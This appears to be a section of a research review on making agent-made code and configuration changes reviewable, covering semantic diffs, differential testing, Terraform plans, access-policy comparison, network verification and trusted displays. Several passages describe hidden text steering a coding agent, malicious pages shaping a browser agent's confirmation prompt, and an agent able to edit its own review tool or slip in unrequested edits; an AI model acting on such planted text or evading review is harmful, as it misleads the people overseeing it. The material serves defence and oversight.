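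SymDiff, from Microsoft Research, works this way. Hanam and colleagues report that checking a single function can take from a few seconds to more than an hour, so developers mostly reserve equivalence checking for critical code. Checking only small pieces of code takes less time. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (2016) did this to shorten lists of code that a change might affect. For example, if an edit turns `x = y` into `x = y + 0`, the analysis can ignore everything that depends on `x`. The method shortened the lists in a test on 164 real changes from five projects.

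No checker can decide, for every pair of function versions, whether the two behave the same. Suppose the old version of a function returns 0, and the new version runs some program P first and then returns 0. The two behave the same exactly when P eventually stops. A tool that could decide equivalence for all programs could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A tool may still be able to decide particular pairs, and the shipping function is an easy case.

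A tool therefore needs a way to handle cases it can't decide. It can list everything the change might affect, which produces false alarms, or list only the differences it has found, which leaves some out. Many tools do a little of both. The analysis that Hanam and colleagues built ignores parts of JavaScript, such as code that a program creates while running, so it can miss real effects. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026), which adds a language model to this kind of analysis, notes that existing tools often still report too much or too little. "Proved the same" and "found no difference" are very different results, and a display that marks both with a green tick encourages reviewers to approve changes without checking them carefully. The display should also show when the checker ran out of time.

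Even a proof covers only what the checker compares. The shop's longer payment timeout might not change the result of any single checkout, so a checker that compares outputs could pass it, even though the longer timeout may cause the shop to run out of connections.

### Running the old and new versions

A more practical way to find differences is to run the same test on both versions and compare the results. *ADAPT* (2026) generates tests that fail on the code before a pull request and pass on the code after it. A test that passes on both versions doesn't show what the change did. In the shipping example, a test that expects a shipping charge on an order worth exactly 50 passes on both, because both versions charge for shipping.

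A test failure on the old version may also reveal very little. If a test calls `delivery_fee` directly, it fails on the old version because no function of that name exists there. A more useful test would go through the checkout, which exists in both versions.

Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, use a similar approach for private functions, which outside code isn't supposed to call. Their tool follows the calls backwards to a public function, then gives a language model that route, the diff and the project's documentation. The model writes tests, and the tool runs them on both versions. If some changed lines never ran, the tool tells the model which ones and asks again. It reports a difference if:

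- only one version fails with an error,
- both fail with different kinds of error, or
- both finish but give different outputs.

The tool removes incidental differences such as timestamps. It also runs each test again on both versions and discards any test whose result changes.

DiffTestGen found a difference in behaviour in 78.2 percent of 463 pull requests from popular Python projects. The others may not have changed behaviour, or the tests may have missed the change. Hu and colleagues left out pull requests that changed more than three non-test source files, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool would work on an agent's larger changes.

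Most changes are supposed to alter behaviour, so a reviewer who finds a difference still has to decide whether it was intended. A test that expects free shipping on an order worth 20 records the mistake as intended behaviour, even though it fails on the shop's old version and passes on the new one, as a test of a correct change would. If the same agent wrote the code and the test, the reviewer should read the test as a description of what the shop now does and ask whether anyone wanted that. Testora, a tool that Hu and colleagues combined with DiffTestGen, compares each difference with the pull request's description. This can catch unintended side effects, but not a mistake that appears in both the description and the code.

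*Semantics-Assisted Code Review* (Menarini, Yan and Griswold, 2017) presents Getty, a tool that summarises how code behaves across a project's whole test suite. Getty records values while the tests run and lists patterns that held every time, such as "this function always returns true". It then shows which patterns a change added or removed. It can also run the same tests on both versions of the code to separate the effect of new code from that of new tests.

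In one case, Getty showed that a function for comparing numbers always returned true at one point, which suggested that the tests had only compared equal numbers there. The researchers tried two very large, unequal numbers and found a bug that the project's developers did not know about. The analysis took more than three hours for this fairly small library before the researchers spread the work over several machines. Getty also can't analyse behaviour that the tests never reach.

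### Approving a rule instead of its results

Renaming the shipping function also means editing every place that calls it. If there are 400 calls, a reviewer reading through the nearly identical edits can easily miss one that differs. The reviewer can instead approve the rule that produces the edits.

Coccinelle, a tool that Linux kernel developers use to edit C code, applies rules called semantic patches. If the shop's code were in C, the rule could be:

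```
@@
expression E;
@@
- shipping_fee(E)
+ delivery_fee(E)
```

Here `E` stands for any expression, so the rule matches `shipping_fee(order)` and `shipping_fee(find_order(id))`, whatever the spacing. The pattern applies to the structure of the code, so it ignores comments that mention `shipping_fee`, which a text search would match.

*Software Engineering at Google* (2020) describes a similar approach that Google uses for what it calls large-scale changes. One program generates the edits, and another splits them into smaller changes that go through testing and review separately. A reviewer with authority over the whole code base can use pattern-matching tools to approve the edits that match the expected pattern, and then read only the unusual ones.

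Some rules can't be applied correctly unless a person helps identify where they apply. *Semantic Patches for Adaptation of JavaScript Programs to Evolving Libraries* introduces JSFIX, which updates programs after a library they use has changed. JSFIX estimates which parts of a program the change affects, then asks the developer questions to rule out false matches. It was tested on 12 libraries and 203 programs that used them. If the developer answers a question wrongly, JSFIX can still apply a correct rule in the wrong place.

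Approving the rule is sound only if the rule fully determines the edits. The same version of the tool must produce the same result whenever it applies the rule to the same code, and any edits added by hand afterwards need a separate review. Anyone can then check the change by running the rule again and comparing the files. But a rule can produce predictable edits and still be wrong. A rule that raised every timeout in the shop to 30 seconds would do so consistently and could cause an outage in each service it touched. The reviewer still needs to look at a sample of the matches, especially where the surrounding code is unusual.

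An instruction to a coding agent usually doesn't meet this standard. A language model's output is normally partly random, so "rename this function everywhere" can produce different edits on different runs. The result also depends on which files the agent reads, and it can change when the provider updates the model. The agent might rename 399 calls correctly and make an unrequested change to the last one, so a reviewer who has approved only the instruction knows little about the edits.

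There are two ways around this. The agent can write the rule and leave an ordinary program to apply it, so the reviewer only has to judge a few lines. Or the agent can make the edits itself, even if its edits vary from run to run, as long as a deterministic program checks each one against an approved pattern and sends the exceptions to a person.

### Do these displays help people?

The evidence is limited. A total of 56 people tried *RAID*, Getty and the three tools below, and only Hanam and colleagues measured how often people found planted bugs in a diff.

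The researchers recruited eight graduate students and three professional developers to review changes to unfamiliar JavaScript projects. Their tool, SemCIA, starts from a tree diff and separates four kinds of effect: new or changed calls, changed conditions, changed values and changed variables. A reviewer picks one kind and sees only the relevant code. The researchers compared SemCIA with an ordinary line diff and with a line diff that included traditional impact analysis, which traces everything that might depend on an edited line.

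The traditional analysis gave no significant benefit. Hanam and colleagues blame irrelevant results, many of which came from the line diff. When they based their own analysis on a line diff instead of a tree diff, 23 to 49 percent of the links it reported were false. SemCIA did better on three of the four tasks. The table below gives success rates for three changes, in the same order in each cell.

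| What participants looked for | Time saved against a line diff | Success with a line diff | Success with SemCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a variable that hides another of the same name | 46–75% | 0%, 60%, 100% | 80%, 100%, 100% |
| a call with wrong or missing inputs | 76–84% | 67%, 50%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| all calls to functions whose behaviour changed | 29–59% | 100%, 29%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
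| a faulty condition | no clear difference | 75%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The time savings in the first three rows were statistically significant, but each success rate for the line diff comes from only two to five reviews. Participants also knew what kind of bug to look for, unlike real reviewers. SemCIA helped most when participants would otherwise have had to search the file for related code. Faulty conditions were already easy to find in a line diff, and some participants said SemCIA made the task harder because it hid the surrounding code. The shop's flipped comparison is also a faulty condition, but the move makes it harder to spot than the ones in the study.

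In Getty's trial, 18 participants reviewed three changes in pairs, six pairs using Getty and three using GitHub's diffs. All six Getty pairs found that tests were missing for two of the changes. For one of those two, only one GitHub pair correctly identified the missing tests. Menarini and colleagues observed that people using Getty formed a suspicion from the changed patterns and then checked the code, while the others read widely and grew tired. But one change also had a subtle bug that Getty could not show, and the pair of novices struggled to understand some of the patterns.

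In *CG-Diff*, Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026) tried a simpler use of structure, a display that puts a changed function next to the changed functions it calls, even if they are in different files. In 15 pull requests that they inspected by hand, 58 of the 110 calls that a reviewer needed to follow led to another file. Seven developers each reviewed one pull request in this display and another on GitHub. The display helped them orient themselves and navigate the code, but edits outside any function, such as a change to a timeout stored as a global setting, were harder to notice.

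*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these tools that was tested on agents' changes as they happened. Twelve developers used its visual diff for a week while they worked with coding agents on their own projects. The diff draws a program's parts and the connections between them, then marks what the agent added, modified or removed. A developer can start with the whole system and zoom in on one component.

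The map helped several participants catch problems. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust and saw from a "-1" on the map that the agent had removed a warning sound. Another had asked an agent to split a program into modules. The map showed no new parts, so the developer became suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken. Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the system, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent.

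Those answers are encouraging, but they measure confidence rather than accuracy. Sahni and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say whether a line diff or a written summary would have revealed the same problems. Rasoi would also be little help with the shipping function, because flipping a comparison doesn't change how the parts of a program connect.

Rasoi's map also differs from the other diffs because the developer's coding agent writes the description that Rasoi draws. The agent reads the code and follows instructions that come with the tool. Rasoi then compares one description with the next. If the agent had left the warning sound out of its first description, Rasoi could not have marked the sound as removed.

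## How can a reviewer see what a configuration change will do?

A configuration change is often much shorter than a code change, but its effect depends more on things outside the file. The online shop's timeout edit is one line in any kind of diff. To judge it, a reviewer needs to know how many connections the shop has, whether another file overrides the setting, and what is running now. Some tools can provide some of this information by previewing a change against the live system, searching for requests that the old and new rules treat differently, or simulating a whole network.

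### What the text leaves out

A setting missing from a file usually still has a value, because the software fills in a default. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues give an example from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Two policies for a message queue both seem to accept messages only from one named source. The condition in one of them has an extra prefix, `ForAllValues`, which makes the condition true whenever a request names no source. Under that policy, anyone can send messages to the queue.

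Rules can also contradict each other, so the effect of one rule depends on which takes precedence. In XACML, a standard language for access policies, the policy's author chooses whether a permission, a refusal or the first matching rule wins (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005, *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*). Swapping two rules can change who can read a file only if the first matching rule wins. In AWS's policy language, the order never matters because a refusal always wins.

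A change's effect also depends on the current state of the system. A line that sets the number of checkout servers to four adds two if the shop is running two, but shuts down six if it is running ten. Other programs may also rely on what the line changes, even if nobody involved in the review knows about them.

### How a permissions change disrupted Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites. On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a group of database servers. Users already had implicit access to certain underlying tables, and the change made this access explicit. Cloudflare (2025) explains what happened next:

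1. Every five minutes, a program asked the database for the columns of a table and used the answer to build a data file for Cloudflare's bot detection software.
2. The query did not specify which database it meant. Once the underlying tables became visible, it returned their columns as well, and the number of rows more than doubled.
3. An automated system copied the file to machines across the whole network.
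4. The software there had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the software crashed.

Websites that depended on Cloudflare returned errors for about three hours before most traffic recovered. The company called the outage its worst since 2019. The engineers were updating the database servers gradually, so at first the program produced a good file or a bad one depending on which server answered. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the team initially suspected an attack.

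A careful reviewer would probably have approved the permissions change, because the new permissions were the ones the engineers wanted and its text did not mention bot detection. Nobody could review the data file either, since a program rebuilt it every five minutes. Comparing the new file with the previous one would have exposed the duplicate rows, but someone would have had to know that the permissions change could affect that file.

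### What does a dry run compute?

Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, computes dry runs, or previews of changes, for cloud infrastructure that engineers describe in text files. It also keeps its own record of the objects it manages, such as servers, databases and network rules, and the real objects run at the cloud provider. The command `terraform plan` brings all three together, as HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes:

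1. It reads the current settings of the real objects and brings its record up to date.
2. It compares the record with the text files.
3. It lists the actions that would make the real objects match the files.

Terraform creates an object that appears only in the files and deletes one that appears only in its record. If an object appears in both with different settings, Terraform updates it. If a setting can't be changed on an existing object, Terraform replaces the object, normally by deleting the old one and then creating a new one.

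Suppose the shop's agent moves the order database to another data centre and makes a few other edits. In the text, the move changes a single letter. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
-/+ database "orders"
      zone:     "a" -> "b"    (forces replacement)
      address:  "10.0.0.7" -> (known after apply)
  ~ server "checkout"
      memory:   "8 GB" -> "16 GB"
  + server "checkout_spare"
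      id:       (known after apply)
  - network_rule "old_office"
```

Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy.
```

A plus sign marks a creation, a tilde an update and a minus sign a deletion. The combined sign beside the database marks a replacement, so Terraform would delete the shop's orders and create an empty database. Few reviewers would guess this from a diff that turns `a` into `b`. The summary line counts the replacement as one addition and one deletion, so someone who reads only that line can't tell whether the plan destroys customer orders or an unused server.

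The plan also leaves out some values. According to Mintlify's *Execution Plans*, "known after apply" marks a value that the provider sets only when Terraform carries out the plan, such as a new object's address. If a firewall rule refers to the database's address, the plan can show that the rule will change, but not which address it will contain. The reviewer can check where the address comes from, but can't check the address itself until Terraform has applied the plan. Terraform also hides passwords and other secrets in the plan, according to course notes from KodeKloud, so a reviewer can't see whether a new one is correct.

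### What if someone has changed the system by hand?

Configuration drift is a difference between the real infrastructure and the files that are supposed to describe it. According to *RIVA* (2026), it can begin when a provider creates an object with missing or wrong settings and reports no error. It can also begin later, when someone makes an emergency fix by hand or an automatic system adds capacity.

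Suppose the shop's files specify four checkout servers, but an operator raised the number to ten during a sale. The next plan will include a reduction from ten to four, even if the author only meant to change a timeout. The line diff contains nothing about servers, so the reviewer can see the reduction only in the plan. The plan can't show whether the operator's change should stay. If it should, the team needs to update the files before applying the plan.

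Terraform can detect drift only in the objects it has on record. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) explains that a tool needs a record of a machine before it can query the provider about it. If someone creates two servers outside Terraform, the plan leaves them out. A plan that lists no changes therefore doesn't prove that the files describe everything running.

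Some options make a plan less complete. An engineer can save time by telling Terraform not to check the real objects, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Another option limits the plan to selected objects and their dependencies. HashiCorp recommends it only for exceptional cases, such as recovering from a mistake. A reviewer who receives only the output should ask which options produced it.

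A plan can also go out of date if someone changes the system after the review, so HashiCorp advises teams to check the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can save a plan and execute that same plan later.

Even a complete, current plan covers only the settings of the objects it lists. If Terraform managed the shop's timeout, the plan would show only `5 -> 30`, which the reviewer could already see in the diff.

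### When the plan is too long to read

In a large plan, as in a large pull request, one dangerous action can sit among hundreds of harmless ones. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a tool that sorts drift into four levels of risk using more than 60 rules about the type of object and the setting that changed. In a test on more than 150 collections of Terraform-managed infrastructure at AWS, filtering by risk removed 73 percent of alerts and kept 94 percent of the security-relevant changes.

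If 50 of 1,000 alerts were relevant to security, an operator would see 270 alerts, including 47 of the relevant ones. That leaves far fewer alerts to review, but the three hidden changes could include a database that is now open to the public. The same kind of ranking could put the replaced order database at the top of a Terraform plan. It would probably help less with the shop's timeout, because the danger comes from the connection limit, not the type of setting.

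Sometimes the number of actions a change will take is enough to warn a reviewer. In February 2026, Cloudflare deployed an automated task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted the company to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the task was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but left the filter's value empty. The server treated the empty value as a request for every block. The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer blocks from the internet before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later.

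Cloudflare's code review and initial tests had found no problem, but they had focused on the steps a customer would take, not on a task running by itself. A dry run headed "4,306 blocks to delete" would have given a reviewer good reason to reject the change without reading the entries. The company now plans to stop such changes automatically when they happen too fast or affect too much.

### Which requests do the new rules allow?

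Access policies can be compared more thoroughly than most configuration because their languages are simple. A request consists of a person or program, an action and a resource, sometimes with extra conditions. In AWS's policy language, a policy allows a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. A tool can therefore translate a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

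Call the old policy's formula O and the new one's N. A solver then looks for two kinds of request:

- N AND NOT O: requests that only the new policy allows.
- O AND NOT N: requests that only the old policy allows.

If the solver proves that neither kind exists, the two policies allow exactly the same requests. Suppose the shop's support team can read orders but not the card details stored with them. A courier company now needs the delivery addresses, so the agent changes one word:

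```
OLD                                    NEW
allow  support  read  orders/*         allow  anyone   read  orders/*
deny   support  read  orders/cards/*   deny   support  read  orders/cards/*
```

All four rules concern reading, so the formulas need only the person p and the resource r:

```
O = (p = support AND r in orders/)
    AND NOT (p = support AND r in orders/cards/)

N = (r in orders/)
    AND NOT (p = support AND r in orders/cards/)
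```

For the support team, O and N always agree. For anyone else, O is false, while N is true for everything in `orders/`. The difference simplifies to:

```
N AND NOT O = (p is not support AND r in orders/)
```

The solver might return the request "courier reads orders/cards/1881" as an example. The diff shows the rule that protected the card details as unchanged, but that rule applies only to the support team. No one else had to be refused before, because no one else had access. The search for O AND NOT N finds nothing, so no one loses access.

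A single example can also mislead. A reviewer might respond by denying only couriers access to card details, which would leave those details open to everyone else outside the support team. The tool should therefore run again after each correction or describe the whole difference. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) measures the size of the difference by counting the requests that one policy allows and the other refuses. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* turns a complex policy into a short list of statements about who has access. Such a list is probably easier to review than a count, because one new permission can matter more than a thousand others.

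### From Margrave to AWS

Fisler and colleagues' tool, Margrave, compared policies in this way in 2005. It represents each policy as a decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions such as whether the person is a student. Each path through the chart ends in a decision. Margrave combines the old and new charts into one, where each path ends in both the old policy's decision and the new one's.

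In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave lists eight combinations of role, action and resource that the change newly permits, and four of them involve students' final grades. Anyone who knows that assistants should handle only internal grades can spot the mistake. After the correction, every change on the list involves assistants and internal grades.

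Once Margrave had loaded two versions of a real policy for conference software, it compared them in two milliseconds. But its output consisted of lines such as `00100101 N->P`, and the user had to match each digit to a numbered list of roles, actions and resources. Fisler and colleagues acknowledged that it was "not yet refined enough for end-users".

Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues describe, uses solvers to compare policies on a much larger scale. In a sample of one million policy questions, it answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds. When it compares two policies, it reports whether the first is more permissive, less permissive, equivalent or none of these. The version they describe could not give an example request to explain the result, so a reviewer might learn that access had grown without learning who had gained it. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it runs out of time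 or meets a feature it can't handle.

AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* checks whether an updated policy allows anything the existing one does not. It returns PASS or FAIL, and AWS shows how to run it on every pull request. It suits a change that is only supposed to tidy up a policy, because any new access is then a mistake. The courier change was meant to grant access, so the check would return FAIL even if the agent had done everything correctly. The shop could instead compare the new policy with a reference policy that sets out the most access anyone should have. A FAIL would then mean that the agent had granted more access than the reference policy allows.

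AWS has also released analysis tools for Cedar, its open-source language for access rules in applications. According to AWS News' *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025), they include a command-line program that compares sets of policies and can detect unintended changes in permissions. Cedar can also be used to control AI agents. A service that AWS describes blocks all of an agent's calls to outside tools unless a Cedar policy allows them. If such a policy changed, N AND NOT O would list what the agent could newly do.

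### Does the model match the real system?

The solver examines a formula translated from the policy, so an error in the translation can make its answer wrong. Translating a single policy may also not be enough. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a user role called Ace that requests to read photos stored in a different AWS account. The policy on the photos gives access to Ace's account without mentioning Ace, and Ace's own policy allows reading the photos. AWS grants the request only if both policies are in place. A reviewer who sees an edit to only one of them can't tell whether the edit lets Ace read the photos.

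Checking each policy separately and combining the answers doesn't work either. The policy on the photos doesn't by itself match a request from Ace, so the combined answer would be a refusal. Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how AWS passes permission from an account to the roles inside it, and used Zelkova to check the individual policies.

They ran about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests through their model, the real AWS software, and a program they had written from AWS's public documentation. The model and the real software agreed every time. The program was wrong in two unusual situations, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. A reviewer who had carefully followed the documentation could have made the same mistakes. The tests focused on how policies combine and relied on Zelkova's earlier testing for how each policy works, so they are weaker evidence about individual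 policies.

By 2025, this tool handled about two million requests a week inside AWS. One Amazon team uses it to check changes to company-wide policies before they take effect, looking for access that nobody should have and for access that programs would lose, since losing access can cause an outage.

For Cedar, *SymCert* addresses the translation problem with mathematical proof. Verifying five of the analyses that AWS uses in a Cedar service took one day, and extending the system to three new Cedar features took four to eight days each. A proof gives stronger assurance than a set of tests, at least for a language as small as Cedar.

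### Which traffic takes a different path?

The same comparison works for an access list, the set of rules that decides which packets a router lets through. The tool in *Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists* computes which packets a change would newly allow and which it would newly block. An operator can view these packets by port, source and destination. But an access list affects only packets that reach the router, and which packets reach it depends on the routes that all the routers learn from one another.

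Batfish, which Fogel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, reads the configuration of every router, works out the forwarding tables the routers would build, and checks where packets would go. An operator can run it before applying a change and get an example of a packet that the routers would forward incorrectly. It found many configuration errors on two large university networks, and the operators confirmed most of them.

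An example packet shows that something is wrong but not which line to fix. Tang and colleagues (2021) built Campion to find that line. It takes two router configurations that should behave alike and compares them one component at a time, so it can trace each difference to the relevant part of the text. Campion checked 30 planned router replacements in a cloud company's network and found four errors, including one that could have caused a severe outage. At a university, it also found differences between backup routers that nobody had noticed for three years.

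Most network changes are meant to alter something, so the reviewer also needs to tell the intended differences from the unintended ones. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets an operator describe the change itself. For the shop, the description might be "traffic to the payment company moves from link A to link B, and every other path stays the same". The tool then compares the paths before and after the change and reports anything that doesn't match the description. In tests on complex changes to a global network of more than 1,000 routers, 93 percent of the changes took fewer than ten terms to describe. The tool checked 80 percent of the changes within 20 minutes.

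A short description like this is easier to approve than thousands of paths, and its second half covers side effects that nobody thought to list. But like an agent's description of a pull request, it can contain the same mistake as the change, so the person who asked for the change should write it, or at least check it before seeing the result. Margrave's users can do something similar with access policies by requiring, for example, that no change involves final grades.

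### Do these previews help people?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people reject more bad configuration changes when they see a Terraform plan, a policy comparison or a network comparison. Evaluations of these tools have measured their speed, the errors they found or their agreement with the real system. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, since a line diff doesn't show that a change will delete a database or let a courier read card details. Hossain and colleagues' participants approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt showed the consequences, but they reviewed single requests, not plans with hundreds of entries.

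Some effects will not appear in any preview, as in Cloudflare's November outage. Cloudflare used to apply configuration changes across its whole network within seconds, although it released software gradually. According to its *Code Orange*, most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, and automated checks reverse a change if they detect problems. If the network receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare expects that the file that caused the outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

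A gradual release of the shop's timeout change would reveal the lost connections only if the payment company was slow at the time. It would help little with the order database, because there is only one and Terraform would delete it in the first step. The reviewer therefore has to notice the replacement in the plan.

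## Can the reviewer trust what the screen shows?

A reviewer can notice that Terraform will delete the order database only if the screen shows the plan that Terraform will carry out. It usually does, but the reviewer sees only the text and colours that a program has drawn from the stored data the computer acts on. A fault or an attacker can make the display differ from that data.

Cryptographers faced this problem with digital signatures, which show that the holder of a secret key signed an exact sequence of bytes. In 1998, Landrock and Pedersen named the requirement "what you see is what you sign". Nobody can satisfy it literally because, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. One program might show a contract's footnotes while another hides them,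 but the signature covers the same file. Josang and Alfayyadh add in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a strong signature algorithm isn't enough if someone has tampered with the computer that runs it. People could then become liable for things they never meant to sign.

Approving a pull request or a command carries the same risk, even when no signature is involved.

### How Bybit's signers approved a theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet that stayed offline except during transfers. A program on the network controlled the wallet and released money only after at least three authorised people had signed a transfer. They prepared and checked transactions on the website of an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}.

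On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, wrote that day that all of them had seen the correct destination and the supplier's genuine web address, according to Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). But the message they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The MSMT, through which eleven governments monitor sanctions on North Korea, puts the loss at $1.46 billion and calls the theft the largest reported in cryptocurrency. Within a week, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. By September, the thieves had converted all the money into ordinary currency.

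The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop on 4 February and used the developer's access to alter the website, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The alteration affected only Bybit, so other customers had no reason to complain. It disappeared two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025).

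Bybit (2025) announced that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that researchers had found no vulnerability in the website's source code. The source code finding offers limited reassurance, because the website the signers used did not match that code.

The signers all relied on the same website, so requiring three signatures did not provide three independent checks. The same problem arises when two people approve a pull request from the same faulty page. The Indian exchange WazirX had already lost about $230 million in a similar theft in July 2024. Its wallet required three signatures from its own staff and one from a supplier. The MSMT reports that investigators found no evidence of tampering on the three staff devices. Researchers suspect that WazirX's signers also approved a change of control that looked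 like a transfer.

### What could the signers have checked?

Many signers keep their keys on a hardware wallet, a small separate device. If the wallet has its own screen, it can show what the owner is about to sign even when an attacker controls the owner's laptop. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reproduced the genuine and altered requests to see what such a device would have shown, though they don't know which devices Bybit's signers used.

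The visible differences between the two requests were mostly in long strings of digits and letters that people can't read. The most important difference was in the field for the type of operation, which had changed from 0 to 1. Even a signer who noticed might not have been alarmed, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and approved the message without checking it carefully. This is probably true, but to check it carefully they would have had to decode the message themselves.

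The analysis recommends several changes:

- Signers should use hardware wallets that show the contents of a message as named fields.
- Bybit should have used a simpler program to control the wallet, one that could make only the kinds of transfer it needed.
- The industry needs a better standard for displaying complex operations.
- An internal service could compare each transaction with fixed rules, whatever the signers had seen.

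The last recommendation works only if the service checks the message before the last person signs, or if the wallet refuses anything the service has not approved. Otherwise, anyone who holds enough signatures can send the transaction to the network themselves, as the thieves did.

Safe{Wallet} has since added a check that each signature matches the transaction submitted with it, and has promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* reports nine security audits and more than 50 new measures within a month, but those numbers don't show whether signers can now read what they are signing.

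### When the text itself misleads

Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* (2021) that source code can appear on screen differently from how a compiler reads it when translating it for the computer. They gave software makers 99 days' notice before publishing. Many makers of compilers, editors and code-hosting sites added defences in that time, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021).

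Most of these defences make suspicious characters visible. The editor Visual Studio Code highlights them by default, as does Atlassian's code-hosting service Bitbucket, which also explains the danger when a reader points at one. GitHub introduced a warning in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) and added another for hidden text in May 2025. It says AI is especially likely to interpret hidden text differently from how it appears. A coding agent could therefore act on words its user never saw.

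GitHub tells reviewers who see the warning to open the file in a suitable editor and decide whether the characters belong there. Some are legitimate, for example in text written from right to left, so reviewers on a project that uses them often may learn to ignore the warning. In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson also recommend that programming languages forbid the most dangerous uses. This is a stronger defence because the compiler can then reject the file even if nobody notices a problem.

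In May 2025, Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reported in *detecting malicious unicode* that GitHub's existing warnings did not help with look-alike characters. Reviewers and automated checks both struggle to notice these characters, according to heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co*. GitHub told Stenberg the same day that it was working on a fix. Meanwhile, a project whose code needs only the basic English character set can use an automated check to reject all other characters before a person reviews the change.

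### What a trusted display needs

A trusted display is one whose content the author of a change can't alter or misdescribe. It has to meet four requirements:

1. Software generates it from the exact content that will run, without relying on a label or a summary.
2. The author of the change can't influence that software. If a coding agent can edit the review tool, the tool's display is no safer than the website Bybit used.
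3. It shows everything that will happen, or says what it leaves out.
4. The reviewer can read it.

The second requirement also covers formatting. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy display for XML, a format in which a separate stylesheet can control how a document looks. The design includes signed stylesheets because replacing the stylesheet could change what a signer sees without changing the document.

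Several displays fail in different ways:

| Display | Made from what will run | Outside the author's control | Complete, or states its gaps | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an agent's description of its own change | no | no | not reliably | yes |
| a prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` | yes | yes, if the agent can't edit the prompt | no, the script is missing | yes |
| a saved Terraform plan | yes, if Terraform applies that plan | yes, if the agent can't edit the output | marks unknown values | if it is short |
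| the website Bybit's signers used | no | no | no | yes |
| a hardware wallet that shows named fields | yes | yes | yes | not for complex operations |

Bybit's signers may have seen false information on the display they could read, while they couldn't read the accurate display beside it. It isn't surprising that they relied on the readable one.

### Displaying a transaction as named fields

Ethereum has a standard, EIP-712, that lets a wallet show a message as named fields instead of raw data. If the online shop's agent wanted to pay a courier, a display of this kind might read:

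```
action:     pay
recipient:  Northside Couriers
amount:     120.00
```

A person can check these three lines in a few seconds. The standard works much less well when one field contains another instruction. The wallet can label the field "data", but unless it can decode the contents, it shows only digits and letters. According to Rivas and colleagues, this is why named fields would not have been enough for Bybit.

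A simpler wallet program that did not allow instructions inside instructions would have avoided the difficulty. The same approach could improve permission prompts. If the shop's agent can change a timeout only through a tool that accepts a service name and a number of seconds, the prompt can show the whole action on one line, whereas no short display can cover everything that an arbitrary shell command might do. Restricting the agent makes it less flexible, but it makes both the action and the prompt safer.

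### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a trusted display for AI agents that use a web browser on someone's behalf. These agents can send messages or spend money from accounts the user has logged in to. An ordinary confirmation prompt may take its wording from a button on the web page or from the agent's own summary. A malicious page can influence both. Irshad and colleagues express the difference roughly like this:

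```
ordinary prompt:  text shown = f(page's label, model's summary)
action card:      text shown = g(actual action, user's instruction)
```

The attacker can influence both inputs to f. The attacker may still choose a harmful action in the second line, but can't stop the card from describing it correctly. The system works in five steps:

1. It marks everything from the web page as untrusted, to keep it separate from the user's instruction.
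2. Before the agent submits anything, ordinary code reads the recipient, amount, destination and any attached file from the form itself.
3. The code compares these details with the user's instruction. It adds a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or had only asked for information.
4. The browser displays the card in its own part of the window, which the page can't alter, with "Deny" as the default choice.
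5. After approval, the system checks that the outgoing request still has the approved recipient and amount.
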